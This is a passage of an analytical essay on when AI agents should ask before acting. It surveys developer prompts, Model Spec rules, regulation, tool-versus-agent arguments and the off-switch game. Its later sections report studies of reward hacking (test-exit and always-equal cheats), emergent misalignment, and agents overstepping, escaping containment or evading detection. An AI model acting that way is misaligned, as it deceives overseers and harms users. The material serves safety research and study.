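The section soon disappeared from Anthropic's published prompts. It is absent from *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), dated 28 May, from *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), dated 9 June, and from the 9 November text in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). A 9 November revision of Opus 4.7's prompt also lacks it.

| Prompt, 2026 | Section on acting versus clarifying | Rule to search for a tool before asking | Line on attempting an ambiguous query first |
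|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5, 9 June | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, revised 9 November | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, 9 November | No | No | Yes |

Under all five prompts, Claude should try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and should ask no more than one question per response. The section deleted from the later prompts was stricter. It limited advance questions to requests that Claude couldn't otherwise answer, and required Claude to see every task through and not to treat a draft as a finished action.

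Removing an instruction doesn't necessarily change the default, however. Willison guessed that Anthropic had dropped a different line from the Opus 4.7 prompt because the new model no longer had the habit that line corrected. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Training may therefore have made some instructions unnecessary, in which case the preference for acting is now in the weights, where outsiders can't read it. This explanation fits the newer models better than it fits the revised Opus 4.7 prompt, because the model itself presumably didn't change when the prompt was revised.

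The published prompts are also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the updates don't apply to customers who connect to Claude through the API, the interface for outside software. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work. He also found evidence of unpublished instructions for individual tools, and these could well include a rule about calling a tool before asking. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic wants Claude to ask more often.

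Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* leaves it to users to request questions first, and includes a prompt that tells Claude to interview them before it starts.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company aims to train into the model. It takes precedence over Anthropic's other guidelines for Claude, so it is a better guide to the company's settled intentions than one version of a chat prompt.

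Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long autonomous task. Anthropic wants Claude to reduce these delays, for instance by asking someone a question while it continues with other work, or by making choices that are clear and reversible. Claude should be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Claude should also stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and if it can't finish a task within those limits, it should report that and not work around them.

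The Opus 4.7 prompt bases the decision to ask in advance on whether Claude can proceed without the answer, while the constitution bases the decision to pause more on how much damage a wrong guess could do. Claude can start on a vague research question under both tests, because it can proceed without an answer and a mistake would do little damage. The tests give different results when an agent has everything it needs to delete a folder but isn't sure it has the right one.

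### OpenAI's Model Spec and its revision

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) outlines how OpenAI intends the models in its products to behave. For long tasks, OpenAI relies on an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers the goals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause for clarification or approval. A product can have a scope built in, or the agent can settle one with the user. Each scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops unless an authorised person renews it. Shavit and colleagues proposed similar time-outs in 2023.

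A separate rule covers side effects. Before acting, the model should consider whether the action could have important consequences that the people concerned wouldn't expect, such as lost files, spending or an embarrassing email. If so, the model should generally check with the user first. It should also favour methods that are easy to reverse.

OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue this goal autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An agent therefore can't justify exceeding its scope by the good it expects to do.

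On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A model should normally treat instructions as the best indication of what people want, and use judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries and requires human oversight.

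When a request is ambiguous, this puts more weight on the model's interpretation of the person's goal. A model that infers intentions well has less need to ask, but one that takes faithfulness seriously may check more often when several interpretations are plausible.

### OpenAI's guidance on persistence and correction

According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when a user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. OpenAI offers sample prompts for developers who want more initiative, so how readily an agent built on Astra keeps going without asking depends partly on which of these prompts its developer uses.

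One sample tells the model to "bias towards action" and to persist until it has met the user's goal, unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. The model may, for example, resolve conflicts between versions of code or draft a proposed change. Another sample treats phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as instructions to do the work, so the model shouldn't stop after confirming that it can help or proposing a plan.

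OpenAI also recommends that the model first do all the work the user has already authorised, then ask for approval of a finished, reviewable result before it deploys a change, publishes a site or writes to an outside application. This addresses one of the concerns in Shavit and colleagues' paper, because the user can judge a specific result instead of a vague plan. If the agent has misunderstood the task, however, this approach wastes work that a question at the start would have prevented.

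The same sample says the model needs no permission for reversible tasks, read-only actions, reviews, fixes or anything "strongly implied" by the request. These categories can conflict because a fix may be irreversible and a request may seem to imply an action that affects other people.

Astra may also pause because of unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file, which contains instructions for a particular kind of task. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files, and suggests a prompt that requires the model to identify and quote the instruction that made it pause. Another sample prompt gives the user's explicit instructions priority over a skill's. A company that keeps an approval rule in a skill file could weaken the rule by adopting this prompt, since a user's explicit instruction would then override it.

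GPT-6 accepts new instructions while it is working on a task, which OpenAI calls *mid-turn steering*. The user can correct a mistake or change a requirement without starting again, because the system keeps the completed work and includes the correction when the model continues. This reduces the downside of letting an agent start on an uncertain interpretation, provided someone is watching. But it doesn't undo actions that have already taken effect, such as a sent email.

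### One ambiguous request under each text

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Clear my Thursday afternoon." The calendar for that afternoon has a private block for writing, a weekly meeting with colleagues and a call with a client. The agent can edit the calendar and send email, and moving the meeting or the call immediately notifies the other people in it. The user hasn't said whether "clear" includes the client call, or whether the agent should move the meetings or cancel them.

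None of the texts deals with this exact request, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Text | How the agent begins | What it does about the client call |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Looks for the least disruptive way to free the time | Asks, because the answer would change its actions |
| Opus 4.7 prompt, April 2026 | Reads the calendar and makes a reasonable attempt | Moves it if the choice seems a minor detail; otherwise the prompt gives little guidance |
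| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Moves the private block and keeps working on what it can reverse | Probably pauses, especially before cancelling |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Works within the scope that the product or user has set | Checks first if the user might not expect the client to receive a notice |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 sample prompts | Finds new times and drafts the messages | Asks for approval when everything is ready to send |

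All five would let the agent read the calendar without asking, and probably move the writing block, since only the user is affected and can easily move it back. They differ on the client call. The Opus 4.7 prompt gives the agent the least reason to stop, because it already has the information it needs to find a free slot and complete the request. Under the constitution and the Model Spec, the agent should consider the consequences, but rescheduling a call is hardly destructive, and an agent following the constitution might reasonably go ahead.

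OpenAI's sample prompts support both asking and acting. Changing the shared calendar writes to an outside application, which calls for approval as the last step. But the model could also decide that a request to clear the afternoon strongly implies permission to move everything in it. The revised Model Spec doesn't resolve this, because the model can't be faithful to the user's intent without knowing whether the user had remembered the client call.

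The colleagues' meeting is harder to classify than the client call. Moving it is technically reversible, but several people may have rearranged their day before anyone moves it back. An agent that checks only whether the software can undo the move would miss this disruption. So even the texts that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions leave much to the model's judgement.

### Official guidance on permissions and oversight

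Governments write their guidance mainly for the organisations that build and use agents. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It would not normally cover a personal calendar agent, but it could cover an agent that ranks candidates before arranging interviews.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

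The article requires prior human confirmation in only one case, remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the provider can choose another form of oversight, as long as people can still intervene effectively. Intervening is difficult when an agent completes a consequential step faster than anyone can read about it.

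Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to give an agent access only to the tools and data it needs, and to decide in advance which actions require human approval, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time, since people may come to trust an agent that has worked well and stop examining its requests.

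In their written rules, developers mostly ask the model to recognise when to stop, whereas Singapore's advice on access is for the organisation to restrict what the agent can do. For the calendar request, a company could let the agent edit private entries freely but require approval for any change that notifies someone outside the firm. The software would then hold the change to the client call even if the model concluded that the user's request covered it.

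## Arguments for and against building models as agents

Rules on when a model should ask a person before acting apply only to models that can act. In a more cautious design, AI would only give advice and a person would take every action, so a model could recommend deleting a branch but never delete one. Researchers have argued over this design since at least 2012. Developers have mostly chosen to build agents, but the arguments are still relevant to how much a person should approve and whether safeguards belong in the model or around it.

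### AI that advises

*Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) reviewed a nonprofit that hoped to make powerful AI agents safe by giving them the right goals. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected a simpler possibility, which was AI that recommends an option and leaves the decision to the user. His example, in a part of the essay that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver can change the settings or ignore the route, and the program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver.

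Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, including the likely results of A and the alternatives, while an agent executes A. Programmers can write a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate calculating from executing, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all software. He expected advanced AI to work the same way by default, and to be far safer as a result.

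In a modern coding agent, the harness keeps this separation between calculation and action. The model only writes a request, so a harness that displayed each command for the user to run would turn the agent into something close to Karnofsky's tool. But the model now has to act as part of its calculation. A model researching California's energy use, for example, has to run searches and code before it can give advice. Karnofsky foresaw a version of this problem. His tool would treat its data as fixed, or collect more through a few simple actions that people had judged safe in advance. Over time, people could stop reviewing particular steps that had proved reliable.

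Dropping reviews in this way also turns a tool into an agent. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described it as ordinary practice to write a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator needed long experience and many errors to learn how to do this without making a mess.

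Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of safe goals, so security measures would be needed to stop them. His reply may be right about a few reckless people, but it offers little guidance when the whole industry sells agents.

### What agents gain over tools

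Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs because they would be more useful and learn better. Most people want a result, and advice is a poor substitute. For example, a driver wants to reach a destination and would rather not have to drive there.

A person who approves every step also limits the speed of the whole process. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose an agent works on a task for 30 minutes and its user spends another 30 minutes checking the work. Even an agent that worked instantly would only halve the total time. As models get faster, checking takes up a larger share of that time, and the incentive to remove the person grows.

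Human checks can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes were increasingly deciding the games, including slips as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But the goal in chess is fixed, whereas only the user knows which branches "old branches" was meant to include. A user who can't catch an agent's technical mistakes can therefore still be the only one able to authorise its actions.

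Branwen argues that an agent can choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem, while a tool makes its best guess from the data it has. For example, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since an agent that takes no actions except answering is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. That is a large assumption, because an outcome reward can teach a model to continue when it should have stopped. The proof also covers only performance, and a system with more options has more ways to do harm.

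Branwen also doubts that tools are as safe as they look. A summary can leave out a plan's main drawback, and people check advice less as they come to trust it. Advice can also affect the world without the tool acting, as when navigation apps send thousands of drivers down the same streets.

Events since 2016 have supported Branwen's argument that agents are more useful. Kimi K2 solved many more software problems when it could run tests than when it had to write a single patch. Branwen expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but not to remove the pressure to adopt them.

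### Bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could come to automate almost any task without requiring a general agent. People value AI for its services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. General capability could come from a large collection of services, including services that develop new ones, a model Drexler called comprehensive AI services. The model allows agents with stable, limited tasks, but Drexler saw no compelling practical reason to build one self-modifying agent that pursues its own goals in the world.

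Services also let engineers test a component separately, limit the information it receives and keeps, and use independently built systems to check each other's work. Drexler acknowledged that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he thought someone probably would build them unless others actively prevented it. Services could also interact in ways that produced agent-like behaviour nobody had designed.

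A coding agent that fixes one bug and stops is a bounded service in Drexler's sense, so the products of 2026 don't refute him, but they aren't built the way he planned. Moonshot and Nvidia train specialists for separate domains and then merge them into one model, so they can no longer restrict each specialist in use. The harness has to set the boundary instead. The tools and credentials it provides determine whether the merged model works as a coding service or handles someone's email.

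### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to how much control people hand over, not to agents as such. Unlike Feng and colleagues, whose scale is based on the user's role, they base theirs on what the code lets a model decide. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model picks a function and its arguments, or decides whether a loop continues. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

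Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face collected claims about agents from product material, industry surveys and news reports. They identified the values involved, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each. They conclude that risks to people increase as users give up more control. A model's factual error might lead a simple system to choose the wrong tool, but in a multi-step agent the error affects every later step. An attacker who hijacks an agent to steal confidential information can use it to damage the user's finances and find more victims.

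They acknowledge that some benefits also grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more. As a compromise, they prefer a semi-autonomous system that leaves people some control. But they define full autonomy inconsistently. In the text it means writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", while in their table of levels it means only creating and running code, which every coding agent does. The table's definition therefore covers products that much of the industry already sells, though they say nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Under the definition in the text, a coding agent in a secure sandbox is semi-autonomous, and the dispute is then about how well the sandbox contains the agent.

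Mitchell and colleagues reason about risk without measuring it. A simple model shows how even rare errors add up over a long task. Suppose an agent makes *k* consequential decisions, and each has a probability *q* of going beyond what the user authorised. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one overstep is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of overstepping at each decision, and decisions are independent, the chance that it oversteps at least once in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The chance is about 5% over ten decisions and 92% over 500. To keep the risk over 100 decisions down to 1%, the agent could overstep only about once in 10,000 decisions. These per-decision rates are illustrative, and real ones can come only from experiments.

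The assumption that oversteps are independent is doubtful, because an agent that misreads the scope of a task at one decision will probably misread it at the next. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5% of tasks, oversteps on 10% of its decisions in those tasks, and never oversteps in the rest. The average rate is still 0.5% per decision, but only about 5% of 100-decision tasks contain an overstep, and those contain ten on average.

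If a model has a 0.5% chance of overstepping at each of 100 decisions, it averages half an overstep per task, however correlated the decisions are. The probability P of at least one overstep in a task must therefore lie between 0.5% and 50%, so the 39% figure, which assumes independent decisions, is towards the top of the range. If oversteps cluster, fewer tasks contain any, but those that do contain more of them. Clustering also makes oversight more worthwhile, because someone who notices the first overstep may prevent the rest.

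The rate can also change during a task. If the harness condenses a long history and loses a restriction the user set at the start, later decisions become riskier than early ones. A rate measured on short tasks would then understate the danger of long ones.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from how developers train models. A model trained to imitate people can pick up human drives, and one rewarded for results can develop goals that nobody intended. A capable system might then try to preserve itself or gain power, because both help with almost any goal. They can't say how likely a catastrophe is, but argue that risks this severe call for precaution even when their likelihood is unknown.

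Their alternative, Scientist AI, generates theories to explain data and estimates how likely statements are to be true. Researchers could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes agency as a combination of available actions, goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to limit the first two while increasing intelligence.

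The formal case followed in the summer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system in three stages:

1. **Data.** Software labels each source so that "someone claimed X" stays distinct from "X is true". A person's stated wish to survive becomes evidence about that person, and not a pattern for the model to copy.
2. **Prediction.** Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, the Predictor returns Q(y|x). This approximates P_n(y|x), the probability that follows from updating a prior on *n* observations by Bayes' rule. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*.
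3. **Deployment.** Ordinary code decides what to do with the prediction. It compares the odds of harm from releasing an answer with the odds from withholding it, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold α.

If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the logarithm is about 0.70. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives almost the same figure, so α limits the relative increase in risk, not its absolute size.

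Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Serious harm would require it to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. Predictors that do this are a tiny share of all possible ones, and the training signal doesn't favour them. The proof covers only hidden goals within the Predictor, not misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power. Even a perfectly honest Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

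The design is also incomplete. The paper lists requirements for the labelling software but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a foundation, proposes experiments to test the assumptions, and names agentic extensions as a current research direction. The evidence for Scientist AI is therefore still mainly theoretical.

Branwen's argument about learning applies to a Predictor trained on a fixed data set, since it can't gather facts missing from that data. Bengio and colleagues answer that explicit code outside the model can supply whatever agency the system needs, with the Predictor checking each step. This approach returns to the pipeline-based agent, probably with some of its rigidity.

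The Predictor could be useful as a guardrail even if developers keep building model-native agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty, and the surrounding software compares them with preset limits. But a check for harm would not catch every unauthorised action. When Emily's agent deleted promotional emails that she had only asked it to identify, the predicted harm would have been close to zero. The Predictor could presumably also estimate whether she had authorised the deletion, but someone would have to build that check into the guardrail.

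### Whether the risk lies in the model or the harness

While Bengio's programme starts from the model, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) starts from the harness, the software and permissions around the model. Shi and DiFranzo describe a *reduced-supervision paradox*, in which an agent is useful because its user can stop watching, but accountability then depends on whatever replaces the user's attention. A less capable model may be easier to hold to account if its harness limits its actions and stops it before consequential changes, while a capable model in a weak harness may have broad permissions and leave little chance of repair. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes a similar point about credentials, which an organisation can give to a weak model as easily as to a strong one.

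Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for what a reader could learn about each system's controls.

| Feature | Documents that describe it clearly, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Records of its activity | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
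| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

One person did the audit's coding, and some of the systems may have safeguards that their documents don't mention. The audit is good evidence that public descriptions neglect stopping and repair, but it doesn't measure how often weak harnesses cause harm. Shi and DiFranzo themselves say that model safety remains necessary.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio treats that year's serious incidents as part of a longer history of misalignment. Some agents escaped their containment and tried to avoid detection. If a model can look for ways around its limits, the strength of a harness depends partly on the model inside it.

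One model running in many harnesses is a useful test of the two views. Suppose a model attempts to overstep in 0.5% of its decisions. One company's harness blocks none of these attempts, and another's blocks 95%. The table gives the chance of at least one completed overstep in 100 independent decisions, before and after the developer halves the model's attempt rate.

| Rate of attempts | Harness blocks none | Harness blocks 95% |
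|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 2.5% |
| 0.25% | 22% | 1.2% |

The weights are the same across each row, so the harness accounts for the whole difference between the two companies, which supports Shi and DiFranzo. A company can also remove a risk completely by withholding a credential. If an agent's account can't delete remote branches, the agent won't delete them through overeagerness, by mistake or because of a planted instruction.

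The rows matter more to the developer, which can't fix its customers' harnesses. Retraining the model lowers the risk for every customer, including those that will never add a checkpoint. But a bad behavior trained into the model also reaches every customer at once, so their failures will be correlated.

The table oversimplifies by treating the two rates as separate. Instructions and tool formats affect how a model behaves, so its rate of attempts may differ between harnesses, as recent Claude models' trouble with Pi's editing tool suggests. The proportion blocked can also fall if the model responds to a refusal by trying another route. Bengio's objection is strongest here, because a harness tested with a compliant model may not contain a persistent one. Credentials and sandboxes are still the better place to limit the worst possible loss, but a developer can't use them to predict how its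 model will behave where those limits are missing.

### When a question is worth its cost

Stopping an agent before every action would bring back the delays that Branwen described. A simple rule is that the agent should ask before acting when:

p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the resulting loss and *c* is the user's time lost by asking. Suppose a question takes two minutes, including the interruption.

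Suppose that answering an agent's question takes the user two minutes. Archiving an email thread is reversible, so if the agent has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong thread and the user needs five minutes to find and restore it, the expected loss is half a minute. The agent should go ahead without asking, and this would hold for any chance of error up to 40%. If the agent is permanently deleting a folder with no backup, and a mistake would destroy 40 hours of work, even a 1% chance of error gives an expected loss of 24 minutes, so the agent should ask. It could skip the question only if its chance of error were below about one in 1,200.

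Shi and DiFranzo also conclude, without the arithmetic, that the harder an action is to repair, the more review it justifies beforehand. They suggest grouping low-risk actions and pausing before the first consequential change, with a prompt that shows the change's exact effect.

To apply the rule, the agent or its harness has to estimate *p* and *L*, and an agent that mistakes a shared folder for a test copy will underestimate both. The loss may also fall on someone other than the user, such as a colleague whose work is in the folder. The user is interrupted while the colleague bears most of the risk, so a user who chooses settings for convenience will tend to allow too few questions. Unless *L* includes the breach of trust, the rule also leaves out Zhang and colleagues' point that an overstep matters even without a loss.

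Asking also doesn't remove the whole expected loss, because the user may miss some errors. If the user catches only a fraction *r* of them, the condition becomes r × p × L > c. A user who approves almost everything might catch 5% of wrong deletions, so the question about the folder would save 1.2 minutes on average but take two. Since the folder would be in almost as much danger as before, it makes more sense to restrict the action or improve the prompt.

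### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows when an agent has its own reason to let a person stop it. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides. Acting is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *U*, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent aims to maximise the value to the person.

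Acting immediately is worth E[U], the average value of *U* under the agent's distribution. If the agent waits, a rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. It is positive whenever the agent assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

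In the calendar example, suppose the agent sees an 80% chance that the user wants the client call moved, which would be worth 10, and a 20% chance that moving it would be a mistake, with a loss of 30. Acting is worth 8 − 6 = 2. Waiting is worth 8, because the user would prevent the mistake. The gain from waiting is 6, which equals p × L, or 0.2 × 30. So for an agent that would otherwise act, the rule p × L > c is the off-switch game with a penalty for asking added.

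The game also includes the option of doing nothing, which the simpler rule leaves out. If deleting the folder would save the user only five minutes, the expected loss of 24 minutes far outweighs the benefit, and an agent that can't get an answer should leave the folder alone. Asking is still worthwhile, but only just, because it takes two minutes and has a 99% chance of saving five.

The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer about the client call with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which beats acting as long as *e* is below about 43%. Now suppose the agent is 99% sure that the user wants the call moved. Acting is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so the agent does better by acting without asking if the user errs more than about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable if the agent's confidence were justified. But if the chance that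 moving the call is a mistake is still 20%, the overconfident agent gets 2 on average by acting, compared with 7.3 if it had consulted a user with a 5% error rate.

The user may also lack information that the agent has. The agent might have read that the client will be abroad next week, while the user sees only a request to move the call. Overruling the user could then produce a better result than obeying, even though the user is rational. Telling the user about the trip solves the problem here, but informing the user is harder when the relevant facts are buried in hundreds of tool results.

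The argument depends on the agent valuing what the user values. If the user's wishes don't affect the agent's reward, as under a pure outcome reward, uncertainty about those wishes gives the agent no reason to defer. Developers can give it a reason by training it with simulated users who answer questions, as Moonshot did for K2, if they also lower the reward when the agent acts against the simulated user's wishes.

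## Experiments on what agent training does to a model's conduct

Researchers test the same model before and after training it to act, to find out whether the training makes it less safe. The comparison is hard to interpret because agent training usually also makes the model more capable. A model that can barely operate a website can't do much harm on one, so if it does more harm after training, it may have become more willing to cause harm, or only more competent.

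An experimenter could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks for the same time, but rewarding only one for going ahead without asking. If both copies then do equally good work when everything is authorised, but the one rewarded for going ahead oversteps more often when its authority is narrower, the default is responsible. If they overstep equally often once they are equally capable, ability is the better explanation.

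### Agent data and refusals

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models to imitate harmless demonstrations of agent work. Three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters learned web navigation and coding, while two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, learned only coding. The team then gave each model ordinary tasks and harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing.

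| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

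All five models carried out more harmful tasks after training, and fewer refusals can't fully explain the increase. On the web, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often than before but completed two to four times as many harmful tasks, probably because they had become better at using a browser.

Llama's 38-point rise in completed harmful web tasks can be roughly split between greater skill and fewer refusals. Before training, it completed about 35% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, and afterwards about 67%. If it had gained this skill but kept its old refusal rate, it would have completed about 46% of all harmful tasks (0.683 × 0.672). By this estimate, skill accounts for 22 points of the rise and fewer refusals for 16. If the drop in refusals is counted first instead, it accounts for only 8 points.

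These numbers are imprecise. The web test had only 63 harmful tasks, and elsewhere in the paper the same trained Llama completes 76.2% of them and refuses none. It is also unclear whether agent data in particular made the model less safe, since fine-tuning on harmless mathematics or medical text can also weaken safety training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports similar losses on general safety tests after several kinds of fine-tuning, including on benign tool-use data. However, misconduct in agent scenarios did vary with the fine-tuning data.

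Hahm and colleagues' remedy, PING, sets the first words of the model's reply. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web test began with "I cannot". When the team forced the trained agent to begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING therefore searches for a better opening. A language model proposes 100 candidates over 20 rounds, and software scores each on ordinary tasks completed and harmful tasks refused. The winning openings raised refusals by an average of 68 points on the web and 45 in coding, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. The trained models could evidently still recognize harmful requests, even when they complied. PING addresses requests that a model should refuse outright, and would do little for a legitimate request such as cleaning up old branches.

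The setting also affects refusals, even when the weights stay the same. In 2024, researchers found that models that refuse a request in chat are more likely to comply with it as browser agents, and *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes the same gap for agents more generally. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images, first without tools and then with them. With tools, the models failed to refuse more often, by 5.7 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. A study of agent training therefore has to test a model with the same tools before and after training.

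### Cheating in training and what else it changes

Reinforcement learning can also alter a model's conduct by rewarding it for cheating, known as *reward hacking*, when the reward is based on outcomes. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else changes in a model that learns to cheat. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team first told a model about several cheats, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own production environments where the cheats worked. One cheat exits the program with a success code before any test runs, and another makes every comparison come out as equal.

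After the model learned to cheat on coding tests, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

The most reliable mitigation was *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. One version of the prompt includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer spreads to other conduct, perhaps because the model doesn't come to treat itself as a rule-breaker. In a related experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used imitation training on a small Qwen model, with only code that cheated its tests as training data. With two of the four prompts tried, the model wrote more correct solutions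 than before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiment, because its training environments and Claude's weights are private. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it with four open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Even when the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. Wider misconduct was much less consistent. In one test, one 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague for a compliance violation in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in a second, but both runs scored 10% or lower on each of the other tests. Inoculation prompts gave no clear benefit.

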